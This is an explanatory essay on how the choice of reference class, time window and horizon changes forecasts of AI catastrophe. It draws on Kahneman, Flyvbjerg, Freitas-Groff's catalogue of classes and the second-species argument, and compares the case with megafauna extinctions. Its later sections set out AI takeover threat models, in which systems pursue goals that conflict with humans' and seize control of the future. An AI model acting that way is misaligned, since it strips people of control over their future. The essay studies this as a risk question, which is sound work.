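# How the choice of historical timescale and reference class changes judgments of AI risk

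## Reference classes, base rates and time windows

Forecasts of AI risk estimate, for example, how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause a catastrophe this century. The most serious kind is an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. No AI system has caused one, so forecasters have no past cases to count and look instead at events they think are similar.

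People who agree on the historical facts can still judge AI risk very differently because they compare AI to different things. Someone who sees AI as another new technology looks back at steam engines, electricity and computers, all of which humanity came through, and the risk looks small. The risk looks large to someone who sees AI as the arrival of a more capable species, because they look at what happened to other large animals, and to other kinds of human, after *Homo sapiens* spread. The choice of time window matters too. Growth in the richest countries has been fairly steady for about 150 years, but over ten thousand years it has sped up enormously, and a person who starts from the longer record finds another abrupt acceleration easier to believe.

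A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the one at hand. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred within that class. If 40 of 100 comparable projects failed, the base rate of failure is 40%. A forecaster takes the outside view by working from the outcomes of similar past cases, and the inside view by working from the particular causes in the case at hand, such as how developers train an AI system and what behavior the training rewards.

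### Where the outside view comes from

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman traced the distinction between the inside and outside views to a textbook project. In the 1970s he led a team writing a high-school course on judgment and decision making for Israel's education ministry. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman recalls that after about a year he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take. The answers centered on two years, and the estimate from Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, was in line with the rest. Kahneman then asked Fox about other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch. Fox replied that about 40% had never finished and that the others had needed seven to ten years. He rated the present team slightly below average. The book took eight more years, and no school ever used it.

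Kahneman and Amos Tversky set out the theory in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US military's research agency. They separated "singular" information, which is evidence about the particular case, from "distributional" information, which is how outcomes are spread across similar cases. For a new novel, the plot and the author are singular information and the usual sales of novels are distributional. People rely on singular information even when they have little of it. This distorts plans most, because a building, for example, opens on time only if there are no strikes, late deliveries or freak weather. Each of these is unlikely, but the chance of at least one can be substantial.

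The 1977 report called the two approaches "internal" and "external." The current terms, "inside view" and "outside view," appear in Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, which attributes overoptimistic forecasts to the inside view. *Inside outside view*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, notes that people now use "outside view" for more than forecasts from a reference class. This broader use contributes to a disagreement over outside views of AI.

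Kahneman and Tversky did not tell anyone to throw the inside view away. Their procedure has the expert choose a reference class, find its average outcome, make an intuitive estimate for the case at hand, and then judge how well such estimates have predicted outcomes before. That last judgment is a correlation, *r*, which for a useful forecaster lies between 0 and 1. The expert then pulls the estimate toward the class average:

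forecast = class average + *r* × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, similar books average 4,000, and *r*, the weight given to the editor's own estimate, is 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800 copies. If the editor instead picks a reference class that averages 8,000, the forecast rises to 10,400. The forecast changes by 1 − *r* of any change in the class average, which is 40% here and 100% when *r* is zero. Nobody has a track record of century-long predictions about AI from which to estimate *r*. A forecaster who suspects that it is low has to rely more on the class average, so the choice of class matters more.

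The two psychologists acknowledged that long-term forecasting always lacks directly relevant distributional data, because the outcomes that matter lie in the distant future. They considered the demand for nuclear energy in 2000 and the date of a cure for leukemia essentially unique problems, for which an expert has only singular information. They also said that nobody had yet evaluated the procedure systematically.

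### Flyvbjerg's method and the Edinburgh tram

The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a working tool for construction budgets. Reference class forecasting, as Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes it, has three steps:

1. Identify a class of similar past projects, broad enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough to be truly comparable.
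2. Establish how outcomes were distributed across that class.
3. Place the new project in the distribution.

The first practical use of reference class forecasting that Flyvbjerg records came in October 2004, when the consultancy Ove Arup reviewed the business case for Line 2 of a proposed tram in Edinburgh. The promoters had added 25% to a base cost of £255 million for contingencies and optimism, bringing the total to about £320 million. The outside view came from a class of 46 comparable rail projects, according to Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*. Half of such projects overran by more than 40%, and a fifth by more than 57%. The tram therefore needed a budget of £357 million (255 × 1.4) for an even chance of staying within it, and £400 million (255 × 1.57) for an 80% chance.

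The tram that opened in 2014 had a different scope, so its cost does not directly test those figures, but it does bear on the inside view. The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Risk and optimism bias* recounts that in 2007 the project company put the total at £498 million. This included a risk allowance that its staff had built up risk by risk and set at a level they gave a 90% chance of being enough. Railway Gazette's *Edinburgh tram* reports that the inquiry's best estimate of the real cost, for a shortened line, was £835.7 million. Some of the gap may be due to accounting, since The Independent notes that the estimate includes borrowing costs and compensation, but it is still very large given the 90% allowance.

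Flyvbjerg is stricter about intuition than Kahneman and Tversky. He told the inquiry that any departure from the class figure must rest on data, such as a team's documented record of beating the average, and that he had never come across a case where a departure proved justified. But he concedes in the 2006 paper that the outside view may miss unprecedented outcomes and that the right class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies, and both problems would apply to an AI catastrophe.

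### The reference class problem

Every case belongs to many reference classes, and these have different base rates. *Multitudinous outside views*, a forum post by a superforecaster (a person with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments), considers how long Kim Jong Un, then 37, might live. Men in North Korea can expect to live to 68. In Kim's family, a brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. Dictators might make a better class, or dictators of small countries. The class that fits Kim best is dictators of small nuclear powers who know what happened to Muammar Qaddafi after Libya gave up its nuclear program, but it has no other members.

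Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The English logician John Venn gave an example in the nineteenth century. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen but helps nine in ten people with consumption. A doctor advising an Englishman with consumption would reach opposite conclusions from the two figures. Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher who defined probability as frequency, advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. But that may not help Venn's doctor, because there may be good statistics for Englishmen and for people with consumption but none for Englishmen with consumption.

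The philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the problem affects every interpretation of probability, not only the one that defines probability as frequency. Someone who treats a probability as a degree of belief must still decide which statistics should shape that belief, and without an answer the probability can't guide action. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) similarly argues that the hard part is knowing which objective considerations should constrain a belief about one individual. The question of whether AI will cause a catastrophe concerns a single case, and *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, a paper on statistics and machine learning, argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once but cannot solve it for a single case.

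Even Flyvbjerg's tables have this problem. They list guided buses on wheels under roads, with a 15% uplift for an even chance of staying within budget, and guided buses on tracks under rail, with a 40% uplift. If the reviewers had classed the Edinburgh tram under roads, it would have needed only £293 million for an even chance, and the promoters' £320 million would have seemed more than enough.

### Which cases, how far back, how far ahead

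A forecaster chooses a reference class, a time window (the stretch of the past from which they take cases or data) and a forecast horizon (how far into the future the question reaches). Together, these three choices make up a framing. People often argue about one of them when they actually disagree about another, so it helps to vary them one at a time.

Imagine a town that a river has flooded twice in 200 years, both times in the last 50. Nine other towns on the same river have stayed dry throughout. If the yearly chance of a flood is constant, the same facts give these answers:

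| Class and time window | Yearly chance | Next 10 years | Next 74 years (to 2100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| This town, last 200 years | 1% | 10% | 52% |
| This town, last 50 years | 4% | 34% | 95% |
| All ten towns, last 200 years | 0.1% | 1% | 7% |

Within each row, only the horizon changes. The first two rows differ only in the time window, and the first and last differ only in the reference class. A flood within the century is close to certain or rather unlikely depending on the row, even though no one has disputed any of the recorded floods.

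The choice of time window sometimes hardly matters. Flyvbjerg found no improvement in the accuracy of cost forecasts over the 70 years for which there were data, so early and late stretches of that record should give much the same warning. When the quantity being forecast is changing quickly, the choice of window can ruin the forecast. *Multitudinous outside views* gives the example of Tesla's share price, which had spent 90% of the previous year between $200 and $1,000 but stood at $1,800 on the day of writing. A commenter there adds that using a base rate means assuming the past level will continue, whereas fitting a line means assuming the past rate of change will. Both methods require a starting date. The forecast horizon also matters, because forecasters who nearly agree about the next few years can disagree sharply about the century.

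### Four tests for a framing

No formula picks out the right framing, but some framings have much better support than others. Four tests help to sort them.

The past cases in a reference class should have arisen by a mechanism similar to the one at work now. Trams belong with railways in a cost forecast partly because of how they are funded. Rail promoters typically compete for discretionary grants, which rewards low estimates, whereas road money usually arrives in block grants. In a study of traffic forecasts that Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite, deliberate slanting was a stated main cause of error for 25% of rail projects and for no road projects. A class can fail this test even if it looks reasonable. In 2020, users of the forecasting site Metaculus estimated the probability that Ghislaine Maxwell, then 58 and in jail awaiting trial, would be alive at the end of the year. One started from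 the death rate for American women of that age, about 0.3%. Another objected that most of the risk came from causes other than natural death.

A forecaster should also choose the class before knowing whether its outcome suits the conclusion. Kahneman did this when he asked Fox about teams that had built a curriculum from scratch, at the same stage of work. Nobody in the room had yet put the outcomes together, and the answer embarrassed Fox. The tram review also met this standard, since the UK's Department for Transport had published its uplifts two months earlier. This is much harder with AI, because anyone who proposes the class of new technologies, or the class of more capable species, already knows the outcomes.

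Small changes to the framing should not reverse the answer, and the tram forecast meets this test only moderately well. With the rail class, the promoters' £320 million is too low for either an even chance or 80% certainty. The budgets for those two levels are £314 million and £395 million with the class for bridges and tunnels, and £293 million and £337 million with roads. So £320 million is too little for 80% certainty with all three classes, but too little for an even chance only if the tram is classed as rail. There is a good reason to class it that way, so this test works best together with the one about mechanism.

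Finally, the framing should have predicted data that it was not fitted to, and it should have done so more than once. Kahneman called the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke and refused to count it as evidence for the method. Kahneman and Tversky report that when people give ranges they are 98% sure of, the truth typically falls outside more than a quarter of the time, but weather forecasters' ranges for the next day's temperature hold up well, because forecasters learn the outcome of every forecast within a day. No one will get that kind of practice on existential catastrophes, but most framings of AI risk have nearer implications, about how fast economies grow or how quickly AI systems improve, and a forecaster can check those against years that the original data did not cover.

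## The outside view applied to AI catastrophe

People who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe often point out that earlier generations also expected the world to end. Their argument has three premises:

1. The belief in an AI catastrophe belongs to a large class of beliefs that a new world is coming or that this one is about to end.
2. Every earlier prediction in that class has failed.
3. A new member of a class will probably turn out as the earlier members did.

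So the AI prediction will probably fail too, and a person can reach that conclusion without knowing anything about how AI works.

A LessWrong user called taw used an early version of this argument against the "singularity," the idea that AI will improve itself until it transforms the world. Taw put the singularity in the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil," and gave that class a success rate of 0%. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes the argument in a reply, *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010).

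The second premise depends on which cases go into the reference class. Farming and industry each produced a world that earlier people would hardly have recognized, so a class of great transformations includes some that happened. The record is zero only if the class consists of failed prophecies and leaves out such changes. Also, nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction.

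The first premise needs a mechanism that AI warnings share with religious prophecies. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a possible one in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that people who already believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that their colleagues then reinforce the belief. They add that a high estimate of the chance of doom has become a way to show commitment among people who work on AI safety. Groups that waited for the apocalypse may have worked in a similar way. If so, the number of people who believe in an AI catastrophe is weak evidence that one is coming. But this mechanism only explains why people hold the belief, and doesn't weaken other evidence about what AI systems will do.

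### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky's reply begins with cases where the outside view works well. In one experiment, people who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and people who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Japanese students expected to finish essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. They said they had usually finished one day before the deadline in the past.

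Yudkowsky thinks the outside view works when there are many past cases, similar forces produced all of them, and the new case differs from them no more than they differ from each other. He compares this to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar ones. He thinks a self-improving computer program and the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel are too different to belong to the same set of cases.

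A sceptic could answer that failed prophecies vary so much that AI differs from them no more than they differ from each other. That meets half of the condition, but not the half about similar forces, unless the sceptic is talking only about why people believe such prophecies.

The economist Robin Hanson uses a different reference class. He groups advanced AI with the few occasions on which growth suddenly sped up, and expects another such jump. Yudkowsky wrote that if he had to choose a class, he would pick the origin of life and the point when human designers joined evolution as a source of complex things. A prediction of business as usual before either event would have been badly wrong. Yudkowsky calls this exchange "reference class tennis" because each side answers the other's class with one of its own. The class AI belongs to will be clear once the outcome is known, but that is too late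 for a forecast to be useful. He prefers to reason about causes and accept that the resulting predictions will be weak and vague.

Hanson objected in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion with a single projection and had offered many other arguments. He also saw the inside and outside views as two ends of a scale. People near the outside end use surface features that have proved useful before, while those near the inside end use more theoretical concepts and longer chains of inference. He suggested that both sides look at how well their favorite concepts, including Yudkowsky's "intelligence" and "self-improving," had worked for earlier forecasters.

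This challenge is fair, since causal reasoning about self-improving AI had no record of success in 2010 either. Yudkowsky's own reference class has two members, so it fails his condition at least as badly as taw's does. But his complaint about selective choice is hard to dismiss. When Hanson said that the obvious guide to meeting aliens was the record of earlier contacts between peoples, Yudkowsky replied that one could equally extrapolate from that record a trend toward more peaceful contact as technology advanced, and predict extremely peaceful aliens.

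### Warnings about hazards

Warnings about AI also resemble warnings about asbestos or the ozone layer, in which specialists argued from evidence that a product or activity was dangerous. Such warnings have often been right.

The largest check on them comes from Hansen and Tickner (2013), in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of a report for the European Environment Agency. They searched the literature for health and environmental scares that critics had described as false alarms, and found 88. They then compared each one with later scientific reviews. Their table of cases adds up as follows:

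| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain, ozone loss |
| The evidence is uncertain or disputed | 32 | Cell phones, genetically modified organisms |
| Nobody regulated the activity | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism, coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power, hair dyes |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
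| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation, southern corn leaf blight |

Only 4 of the 88, or about 5%, were false alarms by Hansen and Tickner's strict definition, which requires that regulators acted on the suspected risk and that scientists later showed with at least "high confidence" that it did not exist. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was false, but it does not count because no government restricted the vaccine. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently. Even if all 11 of the unregulated alarms were false, there would be 15 false alarms against 28 real risks. Critics had also picked out these 88 as bad warnings, so the share of real risks may be higher among warnings in general.

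The sociologist Allan Mazur used a list that is less open to this kind of selection. According to Resources' notice of his book *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he studied 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that another researcher, Edward Lawless, had already identified. Mazur chose old cases because hindsight makes them easier to judge. He found that warnings from scientists working conventionally at orthodox institutions were true more than twice as often as warnings from government officials or citizen advocates. By that standard, warnings from established AI researchers deserve more attention than most scares.

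None of this gives a probability of extinction. The warning about acid rain was right because acid rain damaged some high-altitude forests, a harm far short of human extinction. The record of hazard warnings supports the claim that AI will do serious harm of some kind much better than the claim that AI will kill everyone. But it does show that the sceptic's answer depends heavily on the first premise, because moving AI warnings from one plausible reference class to another raises the success rate from zero to something substantial.

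The 1976 swine flu scare also shows that an outside view can be wrong even when its base rate is 100%. In January of that year, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. Hansen and Tickner report that, as far as officials knew, every previous new strain had caused a major epidemic. That record covered only a handful of cases. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. No epidemic came, and about 40 million people had received the vaccine by the time officials stopped the program over a possible link to a rare neurological disease.

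### A catalogue of reference classes

One response to reference class tennis is to use many classes at once. The fullest attempt is *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff. It considers superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. Freitas-Groff chose six classes of events that its arrival might plausibly belong to: the emergence of more intelligent species, known threats of human extinction, the growth of governments and corporations, past inventions, existing AI systems, and defective products.

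For each class he estimated the chance of extinction, the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control, or both. He did this for the first ten years, for the first fifty years and, in many cases, for a single event with no time limit. These are his fifty-year results for every class except species:

| Class | What he measured | Lowest | Highest | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
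| Known extinction threats | Human extinction | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Threatening inventions | Human extinction | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Existing AI systems | 8 billion deaths | 0 | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Products | A serious defect | 1 in 5 billion | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Governments and corporations | Share of resources | 4.7% | 50% | 20% |
| Major inventions | Transformation of society | 1.3% | 17.8% | 13.7% |
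| Existing AI systems | Projected share of the economy | 34.3% | 69.3% | 30.5% |

The last mean is lower than the lowest estimate, which is impossible, so at least one of those figures is wrong. Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and non-academic.

The range for products is so wide because he tried several definitions of disaster. The highest figure is the share of American car models that have a recall within fifty years, and the lowest is a rough estimate of the chance of dying from recalled meat. A forecaster who chooses products as the reference class can still get answers that differ by a factor of nearly three billion.

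The estimate from existing AI systems depends on the choice of probability distribution. Freitas-Groff extrapolated from recorded deaths in AI incidents to estimate the chance of 8 billion deaths. The chance is zero under a normal distribution, in which extreme events are vanishingly rare, but as much as 1 in 10,000 per year under a Pareto distribution, which allows for a few enormous events. Neither distribution passed a test of fit to the data, and he regards this reference class as uninformative about extinction.

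To combine the classes, he starts with equal weights, lowers them for estimates that largely repeat each other, and raises them where he thinks the case for a class is strong. He gives the most weight to the species class, the second most to known extinction threats, and far less to the others. He puts the probability of extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. For AI control of resources, the range is 5% to 60%, with averages of about 16% and 26%. He expects the chance of an existential catastrophe to lie between the two sets of figures.

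The two averages for extinction differ by a factor of more than 100 because Freitas-Groff calculated them in different ways. If one class implies a risk of 10% and another implies 0.001%, the arithmetic mean is about 5%, while the geometric mean, which multiplies the figures and takes a root, is about 0.1%. He applies the geometric mean to odds, which makes little difference when probabilities are small. The choice of mean matters more than whether to include the species class, which he trusts most. With equal weights on all five extinction classes, the arithmetic mean is 2.6% and the geometric mean is about 0.09%. Without the species class, they fall to 1.6% and about 0.06%.

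The arithmetic mean is easier to defend if the weights express how likely each class is to be the right guide. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.001% should put it at about 5%. The classes with higher risk estimates therefore account for nearly all of the average.

The control figures need more caution, because their averages of 16% and 26% are not probabilities of catastrophe. Freitas-Groff counts American government spending, about 44% of the country's GDP, as resources under the control of a superhuman organization, but few people would call it a takeover. Automating a large part of the economy doesn't necessarily put AI in charge of it either. He acknowledges that what he calls takeover could even improve humanity's prospects.

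The 2070 date is also less exact than it looks, because several of his tables count fifty years from the appearance of a technology or species. If superhuman AI arrived in 2040, only thirty of those years would have passed by 2070.

### Counting threatening inventions

Past inventions are perhaps the most natural reference class for AI. Freitas-Groff searched a list of historic inventions for those that might have made a reasonable observer fear something like extinction. None of them caused it. That record alone implies a risk of zero, which is too confident an estimate from a short list, so he combined the record with a prior.

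The prior is a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution. It has an average of 50%, and it treats rates close to 0% or 100% as more likely than those in the middle. After *n* inventions and *k* extinctions, the estimated chance that the next invention causes extinction is:

estimate = (0.5 + *k*) / (1 + *n*)

With no extinctions, this becomes 0.5 / (*n* + 1). The result depends on how he counts:

| Method of counting | Approximate *n* | Estimate | Rate that leaves a 1% chance of no extinctions |
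|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct categories of invention | 9 | 5.0% | 40% |
| Single inventions | 81 | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Share of today's emerging technologies that seem threatening, applied to the past | 7 | 6.3% | 49% |

The estimates differ about tenfold, although all three rows describe a history with no extinctions. The last column shows how little a short record can rule out. If each category had a 40% chance of causing extinction, humanity would still have about a 1% chance of surviving nine of them.

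How to count inventions depends on whether each one was a separate test. If the first high explosive could not have destroyed humanity, a slightly better one was unlikely to, and counting both makes the record look more reassuring than it is. That is a reason to count categories of invention instead, though drawing the boundaries between categories still requires judgment.

The prior matters even more. With a prior of this strength, observing *n* categories and no extinctions divides the starting estimate by *n* + 1. Nine harmless categories therefore reduce a starting estimate of 50% to 5%, and one of 1% to 0.1%. Freitas-Groff thinks 50% is too high a starting estimate and suggests treating the results as an upper bound.

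Applied to taw's argument, the same formula gives the next prophecy of a new world a 0.5 / 201, or about 0.25%, chance of coming true if 200 have already failed. If those 200 came from ten traditions that each repeated one idea, and the forecaster counts traditions, the chance is 0.5 / 11, or about 4.5%. A record of unbroken failure implies a low probability only when the failures are numerous and largely independent, and when the forecaster has good reason to put predictions about AI in the same class.

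### Whether any class fits

Narayanan and Kapoor reject applying the outside view to AI catastrophe, at least as a basis for public policy. They hold that human extinction from AI has no reference class because it is "an event like no other," though they add that this is a matter of degree. They rank events by how closely the process behind past cases resembles the current one. Coin tosses have the closest match. Car accidents come next, where an insurer's estimate might change by 20% with different data, followed by political events, such as a Greek exit from the euro.

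Narayanan and Kapoor quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who defends the use of reference classes even for political events that seem unique. A Greek exit from the eurozone, for example, could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. They reply that extinction from AI has much less in common with past events than a Greek exit does. They say that animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people provide no evidence about the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone can build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it.

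They contrast AI with asteroids. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can use physics to relate an asteroid's size to how often one that size arrives, so they can estimate the frequency of impacts larger than any that people have witnessed. Freitas-Groff attempted a similar extrapolation from AI incidents, but he had few deaths to work with and no theory for choosing a curve.

A government also can't avoid this problem by trusting forecasters with good records. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a figure below 1%. That forecaster would report a one-in-a-million risk as 1%, which is ten thousand times too high. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts for the more accurate forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better.

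They set a demanding standard because they are thinking of governments that might, for example, restrict the open release of AI models, and they believe a government owes the people its policies burden an explanation that reasonable people could accept. They do not object to such forecasts as academic work. But their argument counts against sceptics as much as anyone else, because if no reference class fits AI extinction, then the class of failed prophecies does not fit it either, and the outside view gives no reason to think the risk is small.

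The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposes a more modest remedy in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), which is to stop using the phrase. He had heard people use it for reference classes, but also for trend lines, expert surveys, averages of several methods, corrections for bias and the feeling that an idea is too strange to be true. One well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive appeared on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class at all. He worries that people trust these other methods because of the good reputation that reference classes earned elsewhere. He opens with someone's remark that any attempt to understand an AGI takeoff must use the outside view, since nobody has seen one. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, because the outside view would work much better if there had been many takeoffs.

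Kokotajlo suggests naming the method used, and calling a comparison an analogy when the cases are few or the likeness is loose. By that standard, taw's 0% is closer to an analogy, or to a sense that the idea is too strange, than to a reference class forecast like the one for the Edinburgh tram, because taw offered no list of prophecies and no rule for what counts as one. One reviewer of the post objected that people misuse plenty of good terms, and that asking what someone means by "outside view" would be enough. Kokotajlo called that milder proposal very sensible but stood by his own.

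Freitas-Groff accepts that people can dispute his estimates by choosing different reference classes, and that they have many to choose from. He replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the spread of results helps to show what range is reasonable. He recommends starting from his figures and adjusting them in light of other arguments. The spread depends on which classes he thought of, which don't include failed prophecies, so it is not a margin of error. But it does show which classes someone would have to rely on to reach an extreme estimate. Among his fifty-year averages for extinction, only the one for known extinction threats, such as asteroids and supernovas, is below 1 in 10,000. He thinks only one class, the fate of large animals after humans arrived, could support a probability of extinction around or above 50%.

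## The arrival of a more capable species

The comparison with large animals belongs to an argument about who controls the future. Gorillas are far stronger than people, yet their survival now depends mostly on what people decide to do with their forests. If AI became more capable than people, humanity might end up in the gorillas' position. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), a page by a research group that studies the future of AI, gives the argument three premises:

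1. Humans control what happens to other species mainly because humans have better cognitive abilities.
2. If something with better cognitive abilities than humans appeared, humans would lose control of the future, and the future would lose most of its value.
3. AI will overtake humans in cognitive ability.

The argument does not depend on extinction. Gorillas still exist, and a permanent loss of control could be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. But many species did die out after humans arrived, and forecasters can count those extinctions.

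### The gorilla problem and the second species

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the gorilla comparison in his book *Superintelligence*, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell named it the gorilla problem in *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell asks whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines.

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo gave the fullest version of this argument in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). He argues that people will build AI much more intelligent than themselves, that these systems will pursue large-scale, long-term goals, that these goals will by default conflict with what people want, and that the systems would then gain control of humanity's future. He is most confident that people will build such systems and least confident that the systems will have large-scale goals of their own. Each step's probability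 assumes that the earlier steps hold, so the four probabilities multiply. Giving each step an 80% chance makes the conclusion 41% likely, while giving each a 50% chance makes it 6% likely.

In 2024 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith called this the most succinct argument for AI risk, but "very far from airtight." One of his doubts concerns the first premise, since chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to mice. AI Impacts makes the same point with elephants and moths.

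Later versions of the argument rely less on apes. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport describes a 2025 interview in which Eliezer Yudkowsky compared humanity to ants whose heap lies where someone wants to build a skyscraper. The builders don't hate the ants but have other plans for the site. In 2026 Russell talked mainly about timing. In *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Gardels reports Russell's view that AI is reaching a point where it will achieve its objectives whether or not people share them. Russell thinks an earlier and less visible point matters more, when the time left becomes shorter than the time needed to solve the control problem. Most of the people he talks to believe that earlier point has passed.

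### Large animals after humans arrived

Our World in Data's *Did humans cause the Quaternary megafauna extinction?* (2022) gathers the losses of large mammals, meaning those heavier than 44 kilograms. It counts genera, which are groups of closely related species:

| Continent | Modern humans arrived (years ago) | Main extinctions (years ago) | Genera lost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 65,000–44,000 | 50,000–32,000 | 14 of 16 | 88% |
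| South America | 16,000–8,000 | 12,000–8,000 | 50 of 60 | 83% |
| North America | 20,000–12,000 | 15,600–11,500 | 34 of 47 | 72% |
| Eurasia | 48,000–40,000 (Europe) | 48,000–23,000 and 14,000–10,000 (north) | 9 of 26 | 35% |
| Africa | Evolved there | Spread out | 10 of 48 | 21% |

These shares include genera that vanished from one continent but survived on another, such as horses, which disappeared from North America. A forecast of human extinction should arguably count only worldwide losses, which lowers the shares to about 60% for North America and 15% each for Eurasia and Africa.

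Extinction was most common among the very largest animals. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 11 of 57 plant-eating species that weighed a ton or more survived. Islands lost their large animals later, Madagascar about 1,000 years ago and New Zealand about 600 years ago.

### People or climate

The extinctions count as evidence about newly dominant species only if people caused them. The climate also changed violently during much of the period, and researchers still disagree about how much people and climate each contributed.

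Svenning and colleagues think there is little evidence that climate played a major role in the extinctions of large animals. Earlier ice ages were just as harsh but did not cause similar losses. Elephants and their relatives survived repeated upheavals over 18 million years in Europe and 16 million in North America before they disappeared from both. The losses also came at different times in different places. In *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (2014), Sandom, Faurby and colleagues compared 229 countries and regions. They found the heaviest losses where *Homo sapiens* was the first kind of human to arrive, and only a weak link to climate, confined to Eurasia.

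Andermann, Faurby and colleagues (2020), in *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity*, tried to reproduce the worldwide decline in mammal species from a single variable. They reached 96% accuracy using human population size but only 64% using global temperature, hardly better than the 59% they got by assuming a constant extinction rate. Other things that grew along with the human population might have fitted well too, so this result is not decisive. The staggered timing of the extinctions is harder to explain without people.

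The best case for climate as the cause of the extinctions comes from North America. *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines* (Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt, 2021) used radiocarbon dates to estimate how many people and large animals lived there over time. Animal numbers followed the climate and showed no relationship to human numbers. Critics answered that nobody has an accurate measure of human numbers for the crucial period. In their reply, Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2022) pointed out that they had used the data and design of an earlier study. That study, *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes* (Broughton and Weitzel, 2018), had linked three extinctions to hunting and five to climate.

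The dispute continued in 2026. Múlt-kor's *Mégsem a túlvadászat okozhatta a mamutok kipusztulását* (2026), an article in a Hungarian history magazine, reports research suggesting that stone tools found beside mammoth bones may have belonged to scavengers rather than hunters. *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks, new perspectives on prey-predator models* (2026) calls the evidence for South America inconclusive.

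The worldwide pattern makes it likely that people were the main cause overall, but a forecaster should allow for some doubt. If people caused only a third of North America's losses, the share that counts toward the base rate drops from 72% to 24%.

### Which victims and which newcomers

Even if people caused all of the extinctions, the base rate depends on which species could have died out and which newcomers might have killed them. Freitas-Groff tried several answers to both questions. The first three rows below are his, and the last applies his method to the count by Andermann and colleagues, who found that 351 of about 6,065 mammal species died out over 126,000 years.

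| Possible victims | Humans as the only newcomer | Average over 8 great ape species | Average over 450 primate species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large mammal species | 50% | 6.3% | 0.11% |
| Large and medium-sized mammals | 34% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
| All mammals, projected losses within 100 years | 16% | 2.0% | 0.04% |
| All mammals, losses over 126,000 years | 5.8% | 0.7% | 0.01% |

The top left and bottom right figures differ by a factor of almost 4,000. His highest figure, 67%, comes from counting large-mammal genera instead of species. His lowest, zero, comes from birds on islands where people had introduced plant-eating mammals. For the first fifty years after a newcomer appears, his weighted arithmetic mean is 6.69% and his geometric mean is 0.524%. Elsewhere in the same document he gives these means as 8.2% and 0.9%.

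Large animals died out more often partly because they breed slowly and because people preferred to hunt them. Humans are also large and breed slowly, but there are 8 billion of them spread over every continent, which makes them harder to wipe out than any mammoth population was. An AI would also have no reason to prefer large prey. Body size is therefore a poor reason to put humans and mammoths in the same reference class, but a class of all mammals is also flawed because it includes many small species that had little people wanted. Neanderthals might be a closer match for humanity than mammoths or mammals in general, but they are a single case, researchers dispute why they disappeared, and some of them left descendants by interbreeding with *Homo sapiens*.

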